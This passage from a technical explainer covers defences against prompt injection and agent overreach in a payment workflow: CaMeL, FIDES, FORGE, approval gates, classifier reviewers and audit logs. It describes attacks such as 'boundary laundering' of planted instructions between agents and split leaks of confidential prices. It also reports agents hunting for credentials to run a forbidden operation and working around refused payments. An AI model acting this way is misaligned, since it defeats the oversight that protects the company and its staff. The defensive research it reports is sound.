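order   = find_work_order("plumber", "Tuesday")
pdf     = open_attachment(order.email)
account = ask_reader("What is the account number?", pdf)
pay(order.amount, account)
```

If the PDF contains an instruction to email the vendor list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because no line of the program sends email. The quarantined reader may still return an attacker's account number, so CaMeL tracks what each value depends on and can apply a policy at each tool call. A policy that requires the account number to come from a trusted source would block the program's last line.

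The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads. Untrusted data can select among the program's existing branches but can't add new ones. For example, a request to do whatever this morning's emails require won't work, because nobody can write that program without reading the emails. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES have reduced task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark by up to 30% and use more tokens than text filters.

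Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using an extended version of AgentDojo. They switched off all policies on tool calls to measure the effect of the separation alone. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

The researchers also built an attack that exploits the remaining gap. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outside address. The coordinator's planning model never read the records, but its program put the summary into the request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent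 both the Slack message and the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. The invoice agent could do the same by pasting part of an email into its request to the vendor checker. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels, so the second agent's planning model reads only the instruction. In the benchmark, this reduced attacks to 0.0%, but it also reduced task completion, though only modestly with the strongest of the five models tested.

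### FIDES hides data until the agent needs it

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's context has so far, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
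- It can have an isolated model answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the labels.
- It can open the variable, after which its whole context carries the stricter label.

In the plumber's case, the model calls the payment tool with the amount $640 and a variable that holds the account number. The decision to pay and the amount remain trusted, and only the account number is untrusted. The clerk has only that number to check, and the other nine payments go ahead.

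With OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent. FIDES with its label checks switched off allowed 21, because the model could still open a variable and follow what it found there. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. The label checks also stopped every attack on a simple agent that had no variables, but that agent completed far fewer tasks:

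| Tasks completed without attacks (GPT-4o) | No checks | Simple agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on the travel tasks. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, and the simple agent lost nothing there because many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Each question to the isolated model also adds a turn, which takes more time and tokens.

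A company may not get the same zero in its own systems. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, and an attacker can use any field that the company wrongly marks as trusted. Labelling everything also takes time. *APPA* (2026) lets a company annotate its tools gradually and keep using those that have no annotations yet.

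FIDES also doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from an agent's choices. If an agent pays a deposit only when a confidential credit report is good, a vendor who receives the deposit learns something about the report, even though no text from it left the company. *SPA* (2026) covers such cases by having each step inside a branch or loop inherit the label of the data that controls that branch or loop, but this blocks more actions. Costa and colleagues consider full protection too restrictive because it would in effect ban every publicly visible action after an agent has read anything confidential.

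In May, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). The confidentiality labels in Microsoft's documentation are "public", "private" and "user-identity". A company that needs a label such as "our staff and the paper supplier" would need to check whether the shipped version can express it.

### Typed answers and human release

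An isolated model alone doesn't help when the agent must learn something from untrusted data before choosing its next step. For example, the invoice agent may need to know whether an email contains an invoice or a question. FIDES can require the isolated model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and record that form in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little for an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on the answer even though it came from an untrusted email.

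The attacker can still make the answer wrong. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, but if the agent asks twenty such questions, the answers together can distinguish about a million messages. Typed answers suit sorting mail better than deciding whether to pay. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the version they tested, so the results above don't show how well this method works.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives the isolated model more freedom. The model may call tools even after reading untrusted data, because its own labels then restrict which calls it can make. It returns a labelled message that the main agent can forward without reading, so the main agent's label doesn't change, but the main agent also doesn't learn what the message contains.

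A person can also release the data. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model the labels and policies and lets it ask the user to endorse data before opening it. In their example, an emailed to-do list has ten items that each need a protected action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten actions separately.

They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to information-flow control. Researchers compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that may do anything, whereas many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action. The table compares agents on that basis, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

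| Agent | AgentDojo tasks completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Simple label tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants, counting the calls that would have needed approval and assuming that users would approve the right ones. Endorsement also carries a risk, because a clerk who endorses a whole PDF endorses any instruction hidden in it. It is safer for an isolated model to extract the account number and for the clerk to endorse only that. Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for confidential data, because whether to release a secret depends on who will receive it and why.

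Another model could make the release decision instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives the confidential records and the proposed message to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". That model could let through a reply that thanks the rival for its email and block one that hints at prices. This lets the agent do useful work again, but the release then depends on a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

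### FORGE applies rules to a shared history

Two agents can also split the leak. The invoice agent reads the rival's email and asks the vendor checker what the company pays for paper. The checker opens the price agreement and sends back the price, which the invoice agent puts into its reply. The invoice agent never opened the file, so its own history shows nothing wrong.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records messages, tool calls and results from all the agents in one graph. Each event is linked to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Policies are written in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. A policy against this leak could look like this, with ":-" meaning "if" and a comma meaning "and":

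```text
Secret(e)    :- ReadsAgreement(e).
Secret(e)    :- DependsOn(e, f), Secret(f).
Outside(e)   :- VendorEmail(e).
Outside(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Outside(f).
Deny(a)      :- SendsToVendor(a), Secret(a), Outside(a).
```

The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning they refer to themselves, so they apply across any number of steps. The first rule makes the checker's reading of the agreement secret. The checker's answer depends on that reading, and the invoice agent's reply depends on the answer, so the second rule makes both secret. The reply also depends on the rival's email, so the last rule denies it. As written, this policy would also block a reply to the paper supplier about its own prices, so the company would need to add a condition on the recipient.

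FORGE also assumes that a model's output depends on every message it was given, so recursion doesn't prevent label creep. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a second kind of policy, which examines the proposed action instead of everything the agent has read. It checks whether the user asked for this effect and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source. If the clerk requests a payment and supplies the account, the agent can still make the payment after reading an untrusted email.

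They compared the two approaches on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Every agent in the table also used a simple defence that comes with the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the permitted tools at the start | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
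| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with its own provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy nearly doubled task completion with about the same security. The 33.2% doesn't measure FIDES as a whole, because the test used the benchmark's standard agent, without the hidden variables that FIDES relies on. The tests also used one fixed type of attack, so they don't show how well the more permissive policy would resist an attacker who had studied it. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked every tool call the attacker wanted. Without those, the attack success rate falls to 0.3% with the FIDES policy and 0.2% with the provenance policy. The remaining attacks involve the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

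The average run took 7.7 seconds with the provenance policy, compared with 5.9 seconds without it. The median rose by only about 6%, which suggests that a minority of runs caused most of the delay. In tests on simulated customer service, the check itself took a median of under a millisecond, but blocked agents need time to try again.

In one test of FORGE, five cooperating agents searched American drug-label data to assess side effects. A rule about the order of events required a supervisor's approval before each session's first search. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved searches in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still answered correctly every time. The average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, and the average cost rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

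FORGE's graph has to be complete. An agent that opens a network connection outside the monitored libraries leaves no record of it, and an unrecorded message between two agents breaks the chain from the price agreement to the reply.

### What text filters promise

A text filter tries to recognize malicious instructions before the model follows them. Some filters are separate classifiers, and others rewrite or mark untrusted text to make the model less likely to obey it. Filters are easy to add to an existing agent, and the agent can still read an email and respond to it. But they offer no guarantee against an attacker who tries other wording. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks got past a combination of two training-based defences every time, and past twelve other defences almost as easily.

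| | Text filter | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for blocking | The text looks malicious | The data's source or readers don't fit the action |
| Promise | Fewer successful attacks | No action that breaks the policy, whatever the text, if the labels and policy are right and every action is checked |
| Effect on honest documents | Most get through | They can block an action as easily as malicious ones |
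| Main gap | Attacks it doesn't recognize | Harm that the labels or policy don't cover |

Information-flow control doesn't guarantee that the agent does its work well. A malicious email can make an isolated model return an empty summary, and the agent will send it without breaking any policy. The model can also misread a harmless document. The guarantees of FIDES and Prudentia hold only if the user and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't cover instructions hidden in a tool's description.

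The two methods work well together if the filter can only add restrictions. It might catch the email that asks for an empty summary, while the labels protect payments from attacks the filter misses. Costa and colleagues mention a riskier combination, in which a document becomes trusted if a classifier finds nothing wrong with it. More of the plumber's payments would then go through without the clerk, but an attacker who fooled the classifier would also get past the payment check.

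## Approval by a person or by another model

The clerk checked the plumber's account number because the labels couldn't show whether it was correct. Three of the company's eleven rules also send payments to her for approval. In each case the policy engine returns "ask", the outcome between "allow" and "deny", and the gateway holds the call until somebody decides.

If the reviewer approves a call, the gateway should run the rules again before forwarding it, because a vendor's bank details, for example, may have changed while the call waited. If the call still passes, the gateway should forward exactly what the reviewer saw. If the reviewer doesn't answer before the request expires, the gateway should treat it as refused.

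*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that when an action is refused, agents look for another way to do it. Suppose the clerk refuses a $7,000 invoice and the agent then tries to pay $4,000 toward it. Rule 5 counts only money already paid, so this payment goes through. The company needs another rule that blocks every payment on an invoice she has refused.

### Consent, approval and review

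At nine o'clock the clerk consents to a task by telling the agent to handle the morning's invoices. At 9:20 she approves one $7,000 payment. On Friday she reviews the week's payments after they have been made. The company renewed its document-signing subscription because consent to the task was treated as approval of everything the agent found useful along the way. The clerk would have found the renewal in Friday's review, but only after the company had paid for it.

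Some products ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions, though part of the gap may be because plans are wrong more often. The person approving a plan can't check details the agent hasn't found yet, such as an account number.

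Reviewers still tire when the check comes at the end. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code that agents submit. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more approving, and their comments suggest this came from habit more than well-founded trust.

### What the clerk needs to see

A request for the subscription renewal could look like this:

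```text
Invoice agent wants to use payments.create.
Allow?
```

Or like this:

```text
Pay $1,200 to the document-signing service

Effect         Renews the contract for 12 months, no refund
Recipient      Approved vendor, account on record
Data sent      Company name, billing address
Instruction    None from you. The agent proposed this after
               reading the vendor's reminder email.
Why you        No open purchase order covers it (rule 4).
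               Your manager also has to sign.
If you refuse  The subscription ends on 14 December.
```

OpenAI asks companies to show reviewers an action's effect, the affected resource and the destination. The line about the instruction matters most to the clerk, because it shows that nobody at the company asked for the contract. The platform has to fill in these lines from the call, the company's records and the provenance log, because a malicious email can influence an explanation the agent writes. The clerk may then read that her manager has already agreed.

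Bare approval prompts leave users "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, people had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

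A platform can find out what a computer command does by trying it first. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a settings file. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with the network off and gives a short report of the effects to a reviewer, here a model. Caper then keeps the result or rolls it back. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, against 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. On a second benchmark, which hid the harm inside tools, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, against 35.3% to 94.1% with the others, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks.

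Nobody can roll back a bank transfer this way, but a payment service could offer a preview that shows the recipient, the fees and the new daily total without sending money.

### How people approve in practice

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later announcement. Because most requests are harmless, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users miss dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

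Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic reviewer, and the testers had less to lose than a developer at work because they weren't working on their own code. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to either factor.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, which jc-aiwiki summarizes, use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. That may work for code, which a developer can watch and repair, but a payment goes through before a clerk can interrupt it.

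People outside software did better in one experiment, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. Those who decided on each action blocked about 60% of the excess actions, and a model reviewer blocked about 54%. People who first wrote their own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules blocked only about 40%, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in their group.

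Some participants may have liked the extra actions, so approving them wasn't necessarily an error. The experiments also differed greatly in how often bad requests appeared, and people probably check more carefully when they expect to find one. More than a third of the requests Yan's participants saw included an excess action, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session.

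The usual advice is to vary the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers and making sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. For example, a clerk judged on how fast she clears invoices is a poor choice to approve the unusual ones. *Habituation at the Gate* also suggests a second review of long unbroken runs of approvals. Sending people fewer requests would probably help more than any of these measures.

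### A model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a model that labels each action "allow" or "block". Auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Ordinary rules run first and allow harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project. The classifier reviews the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Otherwise, the agent's explanations could lead the classifier to treat a deletion as safe, and instructions injected into the results could reach the classifier as well as the agent. Without the results, however, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it wants to cancel if the user never named that job.

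The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and clears most of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and may try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic reports that the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff. The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

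| Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
| Risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, and with 52 real cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The figure in the last row comes from an independent test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits, which never reached the classifier. The pattern across the rows still makes sense, because an attempt to send a password to a stranger looks bad whoever asked for it, while deleting a branch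 can be harmful or helpful depending on what the user meant. Anthropic warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

### Ten thousand actions, ten of them harmful

If agents at the invoice company take 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the reviewer will on average block 8.3 harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. So only about one block in six is correct.

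The table compares this with more frequent harm, and with Anthropic's first stage used alone, which misses 6.6% and wrongly blocks 8.5%.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions in 10,000 | Stopped | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| Both stages | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| First stage only | 10 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 | 1% |

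If every blocked action goes to the clerk for approval, the cautious reviewer in the last row catches one more harmful action but sends her about 810 more requests. She would soon approve them without reading, and the extra harmful action would go through. With both stages, she gets 48 requests, eight of them serious, so she has a reason to read each one. She never sees the 1.7 harmful actions that the reviewer misses.

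These rates come from coding work, and a company's own rates may differ. The company can measure false alarms within days by checking what the reviewer blocked. Measuring misses takes much longer, because somebody has to find the harmful actions among the thousands the reviewer allowed.

### Questions for a model, facts for code

*Think Before You Act* (2026) divides the reviewer's work between ordinary code and a model. Before an agent runs, a language model turns a written policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code that checks records. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks dates, amounts and counts, and a separate model, Kev, answers the questions that depend on the conversation. For example, if an airline's agent proposes to cancel a booking, the code checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and Kev estimates the probability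 that the customer asked to cancel.

The system counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. At 0.03 the system sends the proposal back to the agent. At 0.20 it treats the answer as "yes" and lets the cancellation through, even though by Kev's estimate the customer probably didn't ask for it. This keeps false alarms low, but for payments the clerk should decide the doubtful cases. The company could refuse below 0.05, allow above 0.95 and ask her about everything in between.

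A model's probabilities may not match how often it is right, so a threshold of 0.05 doesn't mean that 5% of the decisions are wrong. The researchers replayed 260 proposed changes, of which 101 were known to be bad and 159 good. Kev's questions caught 32 of the bad changes and wrongly flagged two of the good ones. The questions came from the airline's policy and not from what the customer wanted, and 42 of the bad changes violated nothing the questions checked for.

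The code did more of the work. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, in one run over 50 airline tasks, the results were:

| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

The last two rows differ by two tasks, so it is uncertain how much Kev helped beyond what the code did. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending changes back at random helped as much as the real checks, which suggests that the agent mostly benefited from a second try. In simulated telephone support, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they completed in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. That gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

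Two design choices would be dangerous in a payment system. The agent can revise a flagged change twice, and then its next proposal goes through unchecked. This stops the gate from blocking an agent forever, but it also lets an agent get a bad change through by continuing to propose it. The system also drops any question that flags more than 10% of an agent's logged calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. If the invoice agent often took on unwanted contracts, the system would drop the question about contracts.

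### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

A guardian agent is a model-based system that watches other agents and can recommend or apply limits. Microsoft announced its Guardian Agents in October 2026 as part of Project Perception, its agent-based security system. Help Net Security reports that they investigate why an agent's risk has changed, recommend or apply containment, and use their findings to strengthen policies. People keep control over objectives and "consequential decisions", and a company can require verified human approval for higher-impact actions.

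Containment can take away only some of an agent's permissions, as with the expense agent that lost only its permission to approve. A guardian might stop the invoice agent from making payments after a suspicious email but let it keep drafting replies. If the suspension is a mistake, some payments are delayed, but the clerk can make them herself.

Microsoft's wording leaves unclear where containment ends and a consequential decision begins. Suspending one agent and suspending all payments on the last day of the quarter could both count as containment, but the second is much more consequential. Montenegro observed in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (July 2026) that the product's value lay in acting autonomously, yet Microsoft still kept a person in the loop for those actions. OpenAI draws a clearer line by limiting automated response to bounded containment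 that people have approved in advance and leaving material or ambiguous incidents to human responders.

OpenAI also describes guardian agents that authorize access. This is riskier than restricting access, because wrongly granting the invoice agent authority can lose the company money, while wrongly restricting it causes delay.

### Whether a model can judge another model

Supporters of model reviewers argue that rules can't handle ambiguous cases. When somebody at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account, and the reviewing classifier detected the mismatch. A rule could have blocked that role only if somebody had anticipated the problem, and no rule can establish what a user meant to include in an instruction like "clean up old branches".

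Critics reply that a reviewer may misread the request in the same way as the agent. Anthropic's analysis gives them some support. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, which is the same mistake an overeager agent makes when it proposes the action. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of shared error, but both models still read the user's words and could misread them in the same way.

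Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Think Before You Act* cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that a decision model of Kev's type made errors that overlapped with those of ordinary language models. Even people's errors overlapped with the classifier's in Anthropic's experiment. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed (about 5%). Having a tester review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

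The critics seem right about ambiguous requests, where the supporters most want a model's judgment and where the classifier did worst. But when a coding agent relies on a developer for approval instead, the developer has often stopped reading the permission prompts or turned them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

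OpenAI's warning against relying on advisory checks alone fits this evidence. The warning still allows a review model to point out ambiguity and recommend that a person look. Even a model that can block actions isn't enough protection on its own. For example, auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, but the classifier still has to recognize that an action belongs in that category.

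An enforced check doesn't depend on such recognition. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a written rules file with a gate for four coding agents. One agent tried to run a forbidden operation that would have cleared a shared calendar lock. It used every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. Such attempts occurred in only 5 of 90 steps, and the results were inconclusive under the study's preset criteria, so the study doesn't measure how much a gate adds in general.

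The invoice company can let a model approve draft replies to its own staff, because somebody can correct a mistake in a reply. For payments, the model should only be able to change "allow" to "ask". It might send the clerk an invoice that describes a new contract, but it can't raise the $5,000 limit or accept an account number that the gateway has refused.

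## Telling human actions from agent actions

If the clerk approves a $7,000 payment, the invoice agent makes it, and it turns out to be a mistake, asking who did it is too vague because several parties contributed. The company needs to answer four questions instead.

| Question | Answer for the $7,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the work? | The clerk, who told the agent to handle the morning's invoices |
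| Who authorized this action? | The clerk, who approved the payment at 9:20 |
| Who executed it? | The invoice agent |
| Whose content shaped it? | The vendor, whose invoice supplied the amount |

A username alone in a log doesn't reliably show whether a person or an agent acted. If the log entry for a payment shows only "clerk", the clerk may have made the payment herself, asked an agent to make it, or left a browser open that an agent used. Even if she asked for the payment, the entry doesn't show whether she saw the amount or who wrote the invoice.

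Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential agent action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

### Six entries under one name

Suppose the company's log for one afternoon has six entries, all under the clerk's username.

| Time | Log entry | What happened |
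|---|---|---|
| 1:05 | Changed a vendor's phone number | The clerk typed it herself |
| 1:20 | Paid $2,400 | The invoice agent paid the paper supplier at her request |
| 1:45 | Changed a vendor's address | A browser agent used the session she had left open |
| 2:10 | Exported the vendor list | A coding agent ran a command on her laptop |
| 2:40 | Emailed the furniture maker | The invoice agent wrote a draft, which she changed and sent |
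| 4:00 | Paid $900 | A scheduler started the agent, and the company had entered her name because the payment tool requires a person |

An investigator sees only the first two columns and has to work out the third from other evidence.

| Event | Best evidence | What it settles | What may stay undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Session identifier, device telemetry | Which login made the change | Whether she or an agent typed it |
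| $2,400 payment | Token claims, gateway log | The agent paid, with her delegated authority | How far the invoice or other text influenced it |
| Address | Device telemetry | Whether a browser agent was running | Whether that agent made this change |
| Export | Device telemetry | Which program started the command | Who thought of the command |
| Email | Saved draft, sent version, approval record | Who pressed send, and what changed | Who wrote the email |
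| $900 payment | Scheduler log, token claims, gateway log | The agent paid, and nobody asked that afternoon | Who set up the schedule, if nobody recorded it |

The two payments are the easiest to settle, because an accurate token identifies the agent even though the log gives only the clerk's name.

The changes to the phone number and the address are much harder to tell apart. Both reached the database from the same browser, under the same session identifier. Device telemetry, the record that security software keeps of programs running on a laptop, may show that the browser agent was running at 1:45 but not at 1:05. If the agent was running all afternoon, the records can't show whether it or the clerk made either change. This makes it harder for the clerk to prove which work is her own, even when the agent does nothing wrong.

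For the export, telemetry may record which program started the command. If that was the coding agent, the agent executed it. If it was a terminal window, the clerk may have typed the command, or an agent may have controlled the terminal. She may also have pasted a command that the agent suggested, in which case she executed it but the agent influenced what she ran.

### What GitHub, Datadog and AWS record

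Some products already distinguish people from agents in their audit logs. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields `actor_is_agent`, which is true when an agent acted, and `user`, which identifies the person who initiated the event. If the event came from an agent session, `agent_session_id` links to that session. These fields can show who initiated an event and whether an agent carried it out, but not what the agent read.

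The audit log covers agent activity on GitHub's website and keeps events for 180 days. It doesn't include sessions on a developer's computer, such as the prompts the developer sends there. In July, GitHub made some of those sessions available to some enterprise customers. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls from GitHub's website, command-line tool and supported code editors. Customers can stream the feed to their own security system or fetch the last 48 hours on request. The listed fields include a user number and a time but no separate agent session identifier, so an investigator may have to match these records to the audit log by user and time.

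*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares 121 documents on coding agents and the platforms they work on. It found that GitHub's main list of audit events includes `agent_session_id` only for creating a pull request (a proposed code change). For reviews, the listed fields don't show whether the reviewer approved the pull request or only commented on it. This makes it harder to establish who authorized a change than who made it.

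The approver may also be an agent. Cursor, a coding tool, offers a product that can approve changes below a risk level the customer sets. The product runs under the login of the person who set it up or under a shared service account, and Farrag and Saber found no page saying that GitHub would mark the shared account as an agent. Their preprint covers the products' documentation, not their behavior. Later readings overturned five of its eight original claims that something was undocumented, so the other gaps it reports need checking too.

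Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses similar field names differently from GitHub. When one of Datadog's agents acts for somebody, the `usr` fields identify the agent and the `delegator` fields identify the person, according to Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*. GitHub's `user` field identifies the person. A company that merges the two logs without translating the fields could count an agent's work as a person's. Someone who searches Datadog for the clerk only under `usr` will miss everything Datadog's agents did for her.

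Datadog distinguishes "interactive" actions, which a user was present for and approved, from "autonomous" ones, which a system started. It records these details when somebody uses its chat agent on the full page, but not yet when they use the small panel inside another page. If a customer or another vendor built the agent, Datadog doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from ordinary use of an API key. The invoice agent would be one of these, so Datadog's log wouldn't identify it as an agent.

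In *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, AWS advises companies to separate agent and human identities before any actions are logged. It warns against giving agents human credentials and against sharing one service account among several agents. Each type of agent should have its own role, with a name and a tag that mark it as an agent's. The tag isn't enough on its own, because CloudTrail, AWS's audit service, shows these tags mainly for calls that manage AWS resources. For other events, AWS tells investigators to search by role name, so they could miss an agent whose role doesn't follow the naming rule.

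### How many companies can trace an action to a person

According to Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), only 28% of companies say they can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, conducted the survey, and Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned it. The respondents, whom Strata describes as security leaders, assessed their own companies, and nobody tested whether they could trace a particular action.

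The true share may be lower, depending on the question's exact wording. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports the same 28% as those who can trace an agent to "an initiating system or human". Under that wording, a company that can trace the $900 payment only to the scheduler would count, even if it couldn't name anyone responsible.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations can't clearly distinguish human from agent activity. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026), citing a figure from the same survey, reports that 68% can't distinguish it "very clearly", which may include companies that can do so fairly well. Aembit, which commissioned the survey, sells identity products for software. The answers about credentials are more concrete.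 43% said they used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said agents sometimes ran under a person's identity. Those practices alone would produce logs that don't show whether a person or an agent acted.

### Why an agent's own log can't show that nothing is missing

Microsoft's *Audit*, the documentation for an agent project called Entrabot, describes a log that the agent's own software writes. Each entry has a field that shows whether the agent acted under its own identity or with a person's delegated token, but the software records the agent's name as "unknown" if it can't retrieve it. An action must not proceed without a log entry, but the logging function doesn't enforce this rule, so each part of the agent's code has to. If a developer forgets the check in one place, the agent could take actions there without logging them.

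*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why such a log alone can't prove that it is complete. Suppose the company claims that the clerk approved every payment above $5,000 in November. The agent's log lists two such payments, each with her approval. Those may have been the only two, or the agent may have made a third without approval and left it out. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell which one happened.

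Signing the log doesn't change this. A signature protects the entries that exist, so the two entries have valid signatures whether or not there was a third payment. Zhao proves in general that if the same records fit both a history in which a claim is true and one in which it is false, a method that never gives a wrong verdict has to return "undecidable".

An independent record can distinguish the two histories. If another team runs the gateway and the agent can't alter the gateway's log, the third payment will appear there. The auditor then checks each log for payments missing from the other, since a payment that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened. To show that the third payment lacked approval, the auditor also needs a complete approval log from a system the agent doesn't control.

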